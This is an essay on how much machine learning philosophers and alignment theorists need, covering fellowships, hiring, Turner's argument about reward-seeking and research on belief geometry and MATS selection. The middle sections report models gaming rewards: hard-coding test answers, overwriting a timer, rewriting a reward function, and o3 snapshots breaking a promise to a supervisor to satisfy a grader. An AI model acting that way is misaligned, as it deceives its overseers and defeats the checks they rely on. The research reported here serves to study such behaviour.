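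The Center for AI Safety reports that its fellowship led to more than 25 papers, a special issue of a journal and a forthcoming book. This is good evidence that philosophers can start without knowing ML and publish on AI safety within a year or so, but much weaker evidence that the papers helped anyone make AI systems safer.

PIBBSS also admits philosophers without asking for ML. For a winter fellowship in Cape Town that began in November 2026, PIBBSS (2026) invited people at doctoral or postdoctoral level from many fields, including the philosophy of science, philosophy of mind and ethics. Applicants didn't need a project, because PIBBSS develops one with them during the interviews. Fellows have a mentor, regular talks and two retreats, but PIBBSS doesn't mention an ML course in its call. A philosopher there will probably learn whatever ML her mentor thinks the project needs. Some mentors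 set stricter requirements than the programme, as Kosoy did when she asked for original theorems.

The Digital Minds Fellowship planned to teach some ML directly during a week in Cambridge in August 2026, when 15 people would prepare for careers in AI welfare. According to *Apply for the Digital Minds Fellowship*, the first two days would cover the architecture of language models, theories of consciousness and moral status, and what current systems might imply about experience. That leaves perhaps a day for ML, enough for the main facts about how language models work but not for any practice.

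Philosophers may also be able to rely on collaborators for the ML. FIG's *AI philosophy* advertised projects for spring 2025 at five to ten hours a week, which a philosopher can do while keeping an academic job. The project leads were looking for postgraduates in subjects including philosophy and computer science, as well as people with ML experience and specialists in decision theory.

### Jobs for philosophers

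Paid jobs on the same questions can require far more ML than the fellowships do. Anthropic advertised for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Model Welfare* to join a new programme on the potential welfare and moral status of AI systems. Possible projects included making models' reports about themselves more reliable and allowing models to end distressing conversations. In the August 2025 text of the advertisement, Anthropic looked for significant engineering experience and a record of contributing to experimental AI research. Familiarity with moral philosophy was welcome, but Anthropic said it "will not substitute for technical research engineering skills".

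Eleos AI was looking for similar people in June 2026. Its *Research Scientist* posting lists a record of leading and publishing influential ML experiments, the engineering skills to build the necessary tools, and a doctorate in computer science or the cognitive sciences, though some of these may be preferences. Eleos may have been hiring for skills it lacked, since it already has philosophers. They include Butlin, its senior research lead, and Robert Long, its executive director, whom Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* lists among several who have worked for CAIS.

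Another job at Anthropic, advertised by March 2025, was more open to philosophers. The work involved improving models' behaviour and developing tests of their honesty, character and ethics. Anthropic welcomed a background in philosophy or psychology, but also wanted extensive experience of prompt engineering, which means writing and testing instructions for language models, and skill at evaluating answers on tasks where quality is a matter of judgement. This experience is different from reading knowledge, learning theory, ML engineering or leading experiments. A philosopher could gain much of it by testing chatbots carefully for a few months, though the job also involved building pipelines for generating data, which normally takes some programming.

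Google DeepMind has hired people whose main expertise is in philosophy. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* reported that Henry Shevlin would start in May 2026 and work on machine consciousness, relationships between humans and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence. Shevlin (2026), in *Henry Shevlin CV*, describes himself as a philosopher of cognitive science and an AI ethicist, with more than 20 peer-reviewed publications. His colleague Iason Gabriel was a political philosopher at Oxford in 2017 when a friend told him to apply. Baird (2026), in *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*, says this was not an obvious suggestion. It is unclear how much ML either man needed to know to get the job.

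There may be more such jobs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers, according to University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026). But Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, names only four at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind, though it says DeepMind probably has others. These are small numbers for a whole profession. When the site published a guest post on the subject by Kagan, who has a doctorate in philosophy and cognitive science and has worked at Google, it warned that the reality was "more complicated and less clear" than the press suggested.

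Philosophers seem to have published little advice to one another about how much ML to learn. One useful account is *Writing about my job*, by a researcher who worked on AI consciousness at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The author spent many months on a paper about fairness and machine learning that felt like "an utter slog", later heard that its clarity had helped the application stand out, and suspects that running a reading group also helped. This is only one successful applicant's story, but it suggests that a philosopher could sensibly learn ML by choosing a philosophical question that depends on some of it, learning what the question requires, and publishing the answer.

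The best reason for a philosopher to go further and learn engineering is that it makes her eligible for jobs such as Anthropic's welfare post and lets her test her own ideas. The main reason against it is that near-professional philosophical skill takes years to develop, and companies already employ many people who can code. A philosopher who spends six months on PyTorch may still be a weak engineer and have published fewer papers. Under Demski's rule, which multiplies philosophical skill by mathematical skill, a course in logic or probability would be a better choice. The case for learning engineering is therefore strong for people who want to run experiments on AI welfare, but fairly weak for those who want to work on the nature of moral status or rational choice.

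### Is a chatbot's report of its feelings evidence?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it has feelings, and the chatbot says it is afraid of being deleted. A philosopher wants to know whether this answer is evidence of fear.

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the strength of the evidence, and multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Say there is a 10% chance that a colleague has a headache, or odds of 1 to 9. If people with headaches say yes 90% of the time when asked if they have one, and people without them do so 1% of the time, the ratio is 90. After a yes, the odds are 90 to 9, or a probability of about 91%.

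In the chatbot example, the philosopher needs to know two facts about training. The pre-training text includes many people's descriptions of their fears, and the loss has no term for whether a sentence about the model itself is true. A model with no feelings would therefore also learn to produce such descriptions, which brings the ratio close to 1.

Second, in post-training, developers can reward the model for claiming feelings, denying them, or saying that it doesn't know. If this training fixes the answer, the model will give the same answer whether or not it has feelings, and the ratio is 1. Anyone who dismisses a chatbot's claim to have feelings because developers trained it to make that claim should therefore also dismiss a trained denial.

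The probabilities below are invented, and each row starts from a 10% chance that the feeling is present.

| Who answers yes | Chance of a yes with the feeling | Chance of a yes without it | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague with a possible headache | 90% | 1% | 90 | 91% |
| A model after pre-training only | 60% | 55% | 1.1 | 11% |
| A chatbot trained to claim feelings | 98% | 98% | 1 | 10% |
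| A model whose training text never mentioned feelings | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 85% |

The last row shows that a machine's report could in principle be strong evidence. But developers would find it very hard to remove every trace of feelings from the training text, because almost any novel or letter implies them.

The philosopher needs only a reading knowledge of ML for this argument. She doesn't need to write PyTorch, derive a gradient or prove a generalization bound, and the only mathematics is the rule for updating odds. She does need to know about both stages of training. Suppose one version of a chatbot claims to have feelings and the next denies it. If she knew only about pre-training, she might conclude that the system's inner life had changed, when the developer might only have changed which answers it rewarded. She should therefore find out what the developer trained each model to say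 about itself, by reading the model's documentation or asking someone who worked on it.

Knowing about training doesn't settle the whole question. Children also learn words for feelings from other people, and nobody concludes that their reports are worthless. One reply is that a child learns to say "it hurts" from adults who see her fall and correct her when she misuses the words, which connects them to her own state, whereas pre-training connects words only to other words. Someone could answer that a network might need something like feelings inside it to predict text about feelings very well. How far above 1 the ratio in the second row should be depends on how plausible that is, which is a question for the philosophy of mind at least as much as for ML.

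Researchers could test part of this by adding a known pattern to the network's internal activity and asking the model whether it notices anything unusual. If it reported the pattern in 20 of 100 runs with the pattern and in 1 of 100 runs without it, a report would be 20 times as likely when the pattern was present, so the reports would be good evidence about that internal state. They would not show that the state felt like anything. The model might also have inferred the pattern from oddities in its previous sentences, which many philosophers wouldn't count as introspection. To rule this out, the researchers could count only reports that come before the pattern has affected any of the model's words. A philosopher could propose that control without knowing how to program it, but someone on the project would need enough ML engineering skill to alter the network and run the test.

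## Whether theory goes wrong without knowledge of how models are trained

The advice so far depends on two claims about theory. The false-premise claim is that theorists who don't know how developers train models will prove things about systems nobody builds. The generality claim is that the hardest alignment problems arise for any sufficiently capable agent, so they don't depend on the details of current training.

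Alignment might need a theorem about all capable agents, and a theorist might still get it wrong by assuming something false about the agents that training produces. People disagree about how often each happens, and about how long today's methods will last. A reader's comment on *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* summarises one such dispute. Yudkowsky thought that current ML approaches wouldn't scale to general AI, so alignment techniques built on them wouldn't help. Quintin Pope was more optimistic that they would scale, and expected alignment techniques to carry over as models improved. Deep learning has advanced a lot since then, which favours Pope's view of scaling. It is harder to judge whether the alignment techniques will carry over.

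### Does a trained agent seek reward?

The best-known case for the false-premise claim concerns reinforcement learning. Textbooks describe it as learning to maximise a reward, which seems to imply that a trained agent wants reward. A clever enough agent would then take control of whatever gives out the reward, and perhaps of the people who might stop it.

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that this doesn't follow. In *2025 Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he recalls that prominent thinkers were forecasting disaster as though reward-seeking were part of the definition of reinforcement learning. His own account focused on how reward changes the network. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press changes the network's weights so that the computations that led to the action are more likely to run again. If the robot was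 recognising rubbish and steering towards the bin, training strengthens those computations. It strengthens thoughts about the button only if they helped produce the action.

One training step shows the mechanism. An agent chooses between actions A and B. It keeps a score for each, θ_A and θ_B, and picks A with probability

p_A = e^(θ_A) / (e^(θ_A) + e^(θ_B))

Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The agent samples one action and receives its reward. *Small steps no more* (2025) gives the standard policy-gradient update. If the agent sampled A, then

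θ_A increases by (step size) × (1 − p_A) × (reward for A)

θ_B decreases by (step size) × p_B × (reward for A)

With a step size of 1 and a reward of 1, θ_A rises to 0.5 and θ_B falls to −0.5. The new probability of A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, and the calculation does not use the reward for B.

| Sampled action | Reward for A | Reward for B | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
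| A | 1 | 1,000 | 0.73 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 1,000 | almost 0 |

An agent that knew the rewards and wanted to maximize them would choose B in the second row. The update instead makes the agent being trained more likely to choose A, because it has never tried B.

After this one step, though, the agent still has a 27% chance of choosing B, so it will soon receive the 1,000. *Small steps no more* proves that, for any fixed step size, the probability of choosing the better of two actions with different average rewards approaches 1 as training continues indefinitely. A theorist who knew only this theorem might reasonably conclude that training produces reward maximisers after all.

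But real training runs end, and a language model has an enormous number of possible actions. If the chance of some highly rewarded action is one in a billion on each attempt, and training consists of a million attempts, the model has only about a 0.1% chance of ever trying it. The theorem also describes only what the agent does, not why. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right, which was ideal behaviour in training, but it was pursuing neither the reward nor the coin.

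Turner says he once believed the claim he was attacking, even after a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. So studying theory isn't enough to prevent this kind of mistake. Asking what the update does to a particular network did help, and that requires only a reading knowledge of ML.

### Systems that do represent reward

Turner restricted his argument to policy-gradient methods like the one above. An answer in the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives two examples of systems outside that scope, both of which explicitly select for reward when choosing a move or an answer. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is rewarded for winning and searches for the moves with the best estimated chance of doing so. Best-of-n sampling has a language model write several answers, scores them with a reward model, and returns the one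 with the highest score.

Another answer in the same discussion is more damaging because it uses the methods Turner had in mind. Suppose a simple network with no input learns to choose between two slot machines, and the left one pays. After training, someone fixes the weights and swaps the machines. The network keeps choosing left, as Turner would expect. Now suppose a second network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and the machines sometimes swap during training. After a swap, it might lose five times in a row and then switch to the other machine, although its weights haven't changed. Policy-gradient training has produced a network that estimates where the reward is and goes after it.

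A theorist therefore can't infer from the name of the training method alone what a trained system pursues. She also has to know what the network receives as input and which situations it was trained on.

Turner has since found that his own correction of other people's false premise relied on a false premise about pre-training. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training to become a system's main goal, and that early on the system wouldn't yet have a concept of reward. That may be true of a robot that starts from nothing. But pre-training exposes a language model to text about rewards, graders and AI systems that seek reward, so the relevant thoughts are already there for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Turner writes that he hadn't fully grasped this in 2022, and he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then.

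### What models did later

By 2025 language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test answers into the code. Many people took this as proof that Turner had been wrong. He replied that "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to pass the tests, and reward optimisation, in which a model would choose a high reward over a completed task if it could have only one, and might rewrite its own reward function. He pointed to an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a model towards rewriting its reward function, where the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

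Some commenters found the line less clear. One described an AI that was supposed to speed up a function but instead overwrote the timer to show zero. Another thought the evidence counted against pure reward optimisers, but suggested that training might make capable models into partial "fitness-seekers", which pursue something closely tied to doing well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise warns that focusing only on reward misses similar motivations that are at least about as plausible.

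Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this more directly in 2026. A model whose goal is to satisfy its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) behaves identically to one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish the two, the researchers changed what a model believed about the grader by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other implied the reverse. If each copy then does what its documents implied the grader rewards, the beliefs about the grader are driving the behaviour.

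In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't complete the task without the tool. The researchers applied the method to an early and a late snapshot of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that came before any safety training.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
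|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap also tended to grow on questions of coding style with no moral stakes. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. So reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* similarly reports that a model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions.

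These results don't quite refute Turner. A model that breaks its promise also completes the task, so it isn't choosing reward over the task. A transcript in the researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), comes closer. A user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of text suggests that a grader rewards even ones, and the model answers 4. But the researchers picked that transcript as an illustration, and their definition of reward-seeking also includes models that please the grader to protect some other goal. The snapshots had no safety training, so they may be a poor guide to models that people use. A participant in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* objects that unconditional reward-seeking doesn't explain how models behave in everyday use.

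Turner was right that models trained with reinforcement learning aren't reward-seekers by definition, but anyone who stopped worrying about reward-seeking because of his argument would have been badly prepared for 2026. Both sides of the dispute went wrong at some point because they missed a fact about training, which is good evidence for the false-premise claim. It also suggests that theorists have to keep their knowledge of training up to date, since the important fact in 2022 was the update rule and by 2025 it was what models already know when reinforcement learning starts.

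### Two theories that did not start from current ML

Logical induction, the theory behind Demski's Garrabrant inductors, is perhaps the clearest success for the generality claim. It explains how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, a problem that any reasoner with limited computing power faces.

The answer treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays £1 if the statement turns out to be true. Suppose a reasoner prices each statement in a long series at 50p, although 90% of them are true. A trader who notices the pattern can buy 100 shares for £50, collect about £90, and keep doing so for ever. The theory requires that no efficiently computable trading strategy can win an unlimited amount from the reasoner's prices while risking only a limited amount. The reasoner therefore has to move its prices towards 90p. For remote digits of π, where no efficient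 strategy can find a pattern, the price of "this digit is 7" has to settle near 10p.

Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computable procedure can meet this requirement. At each step, it searches for prices at which the traders, taken together, can't profit, and a fixed point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. A reader can follow the proof without knowing what a neural network is, and no discovery about how models are trained could make it false.

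That independence limits how the result can be used. The procedure is far too slow for real problems, and the proof doesn't show that any trained network reasons this way. To draw conclusions about language models, a theorist would have to argue that the models' probabilities come close enough to unexploitable prices, which would require knowing a good deal about how the models learn.

Singular learning theory has got further in making that connection. Watanabe set out its mathematics in a 2009 book, before deep learning became dominant in the field. The coefficient λ, which Iliad's course covers, is smaller when changes to different weights can cancel out. For example, if a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, u + v, and its loss is (u + v)², raising u by 3 and lowering v by 3 leaves the output and loss unchanged, and λ is 1/2. If the data fixed both weights separately,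 λ would be 1.

This is a fact about geometry and holds however the model is trained. But λ is hard to measure in a real network. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing random weight settings close to the trained ones and averaging how much the loss rises. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that in a language model the standard procedure moves each weight by several times its own size. That changes the model's predictions, so the draws are no longer in the neighbourhood of the trained model. When the researchers kept the draws close enough to preserve the predictions, the draws only reproduced the distribution assumed at the start.

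Ji and colleagues altered the method so that it moves one component at a time and stays where predictions hardly change. They tested it on Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 public snapshots from its training, using a task with nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for instance, the next closing bracket has to be ")". They intervened on the model's 144 components to find which ones its predictions depended on, then compared the results with the geometry. Between one snapshot and the next, changes in a simple measure of curvature tracked changes in how much each component mattered, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of that correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so it is weaker evidence about particular components than it appears.

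Results on small networks are also mixed. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) recovered some known scaling laws but also found meaningful deviations from the theory's predictions. The more ambitious *Patterning* (2026) uses λ to connect a model's training data to the structures that form inside it.

Watanabe didn't need to know how people would train language models in 2026, but those now applying his work do, because they have to decide whether an estimate reflects the network or their own sampling.

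### A prediction about the inside of a network

Research on belief states joins theory and experiment more closely than any of this work. It began with *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). Shai and his co-author Riechers mentor the Simplex stream at MATS. The paper starts from computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that physicists developed to study chaotic systems.

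In the theory, a hidden process produces the data. One simple process repeats three steps, writing 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who sees the digits but not the steps has to work out which step comes next. At the start, each step has a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the observer sees a 1. The "write 0" step can't have produced it. The "write 1" step always would, and the random step would half the time, so "write 1" is twice as likely to have produced it. The observer now assigns probability 2/3 to the random step coming next and 1/3 to "write 0". If the next digit is 0, those two steps are equally likely to have produced it (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 × 1). The step after that is therefore equally likely to be "write 0" or "write 1", and can't be the random step.

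| Digits seen | "Write 0" is next | "Write 1" is next | Random digit is next | Chance the next digit is 1 | Chance the next two are 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the next two. According to the theory, a good predictor has to distinguish the two situations, even though training scores only the next symbol, because the difference will affect later predictions.

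Shai and colleagues applied this to a process called Mess3. It has three hidden states, so every belief about the current state is a point in a triangle, and the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. They predicted that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, would contain this fractal in its internal activity after being trained only to guess the next symbol.

They trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3 and recorded, for every possible input, the 64 numbers that represent its internal state at the final layer. They then used linear regression to look for a plane in that 64-dimensional space that matched the correct beliefs, and found the fractal there.

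A regression on 64 dimensions might find almost any shape, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal was missing at the start of training and appeared gradually. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression put every point in the middle of the triangle.

Another experiment tested whether networks keep distinctions they don't immediately need. It used a process that produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process moves among 36 beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).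 The pattern was spread across several layers and wasn't visible in the last one alone. This makes sense to anyone who knows how a transformer works, because the last layer only has to produce the next symbol. A theorist who checked only that layer would have wrongly concluded that the theory's prediction had failed.

Later work has added detail about the networks themselves. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains the geometry by how attention limits a transformer's belief updates. For that paper, one researcher did most of the experiments and worked out the theory with the two mentors. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes models trained on five independent processes whose outputs were merged into single symbols. The models learned to track each process separately, although nothing in the training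 data distinguished the five.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this to agents that respond to each other. They proved that if an observer's beliefs about two such agents start out independent, those beliefs can stay separate as the agents interact. If each agent has three hidden states and one agent has three possible actions, a joint description needs up to 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 dimensions, while separate ones need only 3 + 9 − 2 = 10. Transformers trained on such data kept the beliefs separate. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a different belief, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. The network was therefore using these beliefs, although the method didn't work for every process they tried.

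All of these networks learned from artificial data. Levinson (2026) looked for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text, where nobody knows the correct hidden states (*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*). In five of 13 promising groups of features, the model's position within the shape predicted its next word better than any single feature did on at least one test. Steering the model's activity also supported the interpretation in only one of those five. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and whether the theory describes real language models remains unclear.

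This case gives some support to both claims. The mathematics is general and came from outside ML, but it became a theory about neural networks only when people who understood training worked out what it predicted and where to look for evidence. They also found out fairly quickly whether they were right.

### Has proof ever advanced machine learning?

*A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field* (2022), part of the Pragmatic AI Safety series, takes a harsher view of theory. It argues that proof-based approaches have seldom advanced deep learning and so are unlikely to make it safe. Its main example is computer vision, which researchers in the 1980s treated as applied mathematics, using geometry, probability and control theory. The essay compares them to someone who wants to build a robot to deliver the post and begins with differential geometry. Many very able people worked this way for years, but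 recognition improved most when others trained deep networks on large amounts of data.

The essay also says that new methods regularly make old ones obsolete. It says that almost nothing in language processing from before 2018 still matters, though datasets and communities of researchers survive. This argument also counts against the essay's own side, because engineering skills can become obsolete in the same way, and it is similar to MIRI's reason for preferring general theory. The essay expected reinforcement learning to be the next field where this happened and advised against basing safety work on it. Large models did transform reinforcement learning, but it then became central to how developers train them.

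Morgan Rogers replied that theory shaped ML systems for decades, and that developers moved to deep learning because it gave better capabilities. This shows that theory didn't produce the most capable system, not that it can't shape one. Safety may require giving up some capability, just as privacy rules deny developers useful data. Rogers added that theorists had described several kinds of failure, including attacks on image classifiers, before anyone saw them in real systems. Since plenty of people already do iterative engineering, a few more theorists might add more than a few more engineers.

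A defender of the essay conceded that if engineering by trial and error can never make AI safe, people should work on theory even though its record is poor. But the defender didn't believe that premise, and thought the lack of usable theory in deep learning made usable theory for safety unlikely too. The dispute is therefore about whether trial and error is enough. It works when people can survive the errors and notice them. Errors are harder to notice when a model behaves well because its input suggests it is being graded, so Rogers's side has a better argument now than it had in 2022.

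More recent theory also looks less like the kind the essay attacked. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) agree that theory still plays little part in everyday practice, but they see a theory emerging that resembles physics more than pure mathematics. It studies how training unfolds, predicts averages instead of proving worst-case limits, and has to match experiments, so a theorist can't contribute to it without knowing how training works. According to the paper, this theory already helps developers divide computing power between model size and data, and carry settings over from small models to large ones.

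None of this directly tests the theory that alignment researchers most want, which would give guarantees about systems more capable than any that exist. Average-case predictions may not help much with that, because the failure that matters could be rare.

### How much damage a mistake about training does

The cases differ mostly in where the argument uses a fact about training. In the table, the damage from getting such a fact wrong increases from top to bottom.

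| Kind of theory | Examples | What a mistake about training does |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about proof, computation or all learners | Löb's theorem, logical induction, limits on regret | Leaves the theorem true, but the theorist may expect too much of it |
| Theorems about any agent that meets certain conditions | Dovetail's work on world models | Leaves the theorem true, but perhaps no real agent meets the conditions |
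| Methods that developers would train systems to follow | Debate | Leaves the proof valid, but training may not find the strategy that the proof says exists |
| Mathematical models of trained networks | Belief states, singular learning theory, ARC's estimates of a network's average output | Produces false predictions, which an experiment can often expose |
| Arguments about what training will make a system want | Reward-seeking | Makes the conclusion false, and nobody may find out for years |

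Building mathematical models of networks takes the most knowledge of ML, but mistakes in arguments about what goals a system will have are more dangerous. Shai and colleagues could train a small transformer and look for their fractal. Four years passed before anyone tested Turner's argument as directly as in the o3 experiment, which required unreleased snapshots of a leading developer's model. Most theorists can't run such an experiment even if they are good engineers, so they depend on getting the premises right.

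A theorist can also move down the table without noticing. Someone who proves a theorem about all agents doesn't risk mistakes about training until she explains what it implies for language models. If she predicts what goals a trained model will have, that prediction belongs in the bottom row, however general the theorem is.

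## What MATS selection data show about mathematics and ML skill

If ML knowledge makes theorists better at their work, mentors might prefer applicants who have it, and fellows who have it might earn better ratings. The most detailed figures on this are in *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses of MATS applications. It is dated 10 May 2026, names no author, and is not on MATS's own website.

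MATS's own pages partly support the analysis. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a programme of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the same size as in the analysis. MATS tells applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them, and the analysis has 126 offers from 2,203 applications, or 5.7%. One of the analysis's 31 parts mentions that someone called Sanyu rescored older applications, and MATS gives the same first name for the person who runs its application process. The figures therefore very probably come from inside MATS, but these pages don't confirm the breakdown by track or the results about skills.

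The analysis's text contradicts its tables in several places. Its method notes cite a file called CLAUDE.md, which usually holds instructions for Anthropic's coding tool, so an AI system may have done much of the work. The tables are probably more reliable than the text, since code normally generates them directly from the data.

### Who got through in summer 2026

Selection that summer had three stages. In the first, applicants chose the tracks that interested them, and a language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short. In the second, language models scored the remaining applications, and MATS used the scores to decide who advanced. In the third, applicants applied to individual streams, and each stream ranked the applicants it wanted. Everyone ranked by at least one stream got either an offer or a place on the waiting list.

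*How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for each track. The percentages below are shares of those who applied.

| | Chose Theory | Chose Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 |
| Reached stage 3 | 229 (33%) | 638 (38%) |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 75 (11%) | 147 (9%) |
| Offered a place | 36 (5.2%) | 107 (6.4%) |

Theory applicants who reached stage 3 were more likely than Empirical applicants to be ranked (33% against 23%), but those who were ranked were less likely to get an offer (48% against 73%). The text of the analysis describes Theory applicants as doing better at most stages, but in its table they do better only at getting ranked. The 23% figure is uncertain because other parts of the analysis count 791 Empirical applicants at stage 3, apparently under a different definition, which would lower the figure to 19%.

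The columns overlap because people could choose as many tracks as they liked. The offers in the two columns add up to 143, but MATS made 126 offers in total, so at least 17 people with offers had chosen both tracks. Those 17 are nearly half of the 36 people with offers in the Theory column, and their offers may have come from streams that do experiments.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes such a case from the autumn 2026 round. The applicant had written papers on mathematics and automated planning, had no ML on their résumé, and chose both Theory and Empirical. Eight streams rejected them before a ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, accepted them. The applicant did badly on the coding test and thought an essay about a research idea had secured the interview. But they also had a degree in mathematics and computer science and a software engineering internship, so the case doesn't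 show that a mathematician can get an empirical place without being able to program.

Applicants' odds of being ranked seem to have differed more between streams than between tracks. According to the analysis, Demski ranked 13 of about 60 applicants and Ngo 13 of 80, while ARC ranked 6 of about 187 and Riechers and Shai 6 of about 241. These are not admission rates, because mentors may rank more people than they have room for.

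### What the Empirical score rewarded

For the Empirical track, MATS combined the scores as follows:

total = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

technical = 0.50 × ML engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

ML engineering counted for 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.175 of the total, software engineering for 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105, and mathematics for 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07. A point of ML engineering therefore counted as much as two and a half points of mathematics. The analysis gives no formula for the Theory track, so these weights matter to a mathematician only if she also applies to the Empirical track.

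MATS also multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they applied to, by 0.85 if it was adjacent, and by 0.60 if it was distant. For a theorist, this discount can matter more than ML engineering does. The total runs from 0 to 4, so suppose each part does too. A mathematician has 4 for research, 4 for mathematics, 2 for software engineering, 1 for ML engineering and 3 for soft skills. If her research counts as distant, her total is

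0.50 × 0.60 × 4 + 0.175 × 1 + 0.105 × 2 + 0.07 × 4 + 0.15 × 3 ≈ 2.3

which is slightly below the average of 2.46 for Empirical applicants at stage 3. Raising her ML engineering from 1 to the maximum of 4 would add about 0.53. Doing enough research near the streams' topics to count as adjacent would add 0.50 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.50, almost as much. A small research project on neural networks, which would teach her some engineering along the way, might therefore help her more than a month of exercises.

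MATS chose these weights by judgement. *Are the composite weights right?* uses data from 480 Empirical applicants at stage 3 with complete scores to work out which weights would have best predicted which applicants the streams ranked.

| Part of the score | MATS's weight | Weight fitted to the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Research, adjusted for relevance | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| ML engineering | 0.175 | 0 |
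| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Soft skills | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The analysis compares the two sets of weights by their AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1. For example, if two successful applicants scored 80 and 60, and three unsuccessful ones scored 70, 50 and 40, the successful applicant scored higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83.

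MATS's weights had an AUC of 0.67, and the fitted weights had an AUC of 0.71. That gain is small, with wide margins of error, and it overstates the fitted weights' advantage because they were fitted and tested on the same applicants. Weighting all five parts equally did as well as MATS's formula.

Mentors may still consider ML engineering, even though its weight here is zero. Everyone in this comparison had already reached stage 3, mostly through a score that increased with ML engineering skill. People with relevant research have often done a lot of ML engineering too, so the research score may capture the effect of both. Complete scores were also less common among the applicants whom streams ranked (65 of 147) than among the others (415 of 644), and the analysis includes no explanation for this difference.

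The ML engineering score may be a poor measure as well, because a language model assigned it from application materials. The stream run by Anthropic and OpenAI gave some applicants a five-hour research engineering test, which 87 completed. Their ML engineering scores had almost no correlation with their test results (+0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1). Their mathematics scores had a slightly negative correlation (−0.17), though that could easily be chance.

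### What different streams looked for

*Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the streams that took Empirical applicants and fits a logistic regression for each large group. Each regression estimates how each score changes the odds that at least one stream in the group ranks an applicant, with the applicant's other scores held constant.

| Type of stream | Streams | Applicants in the regression | Mathematics | ML engineering | Software engineering | Research | Soft skills |
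|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 325 | +1.16 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +0.81 | +0.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 335 | −0.11 | +0.31 | +0.14 | +0.10 | −0.43 |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 325 | +0.15 | +0.23 | +0.49 | +0.25 | +0.46 |

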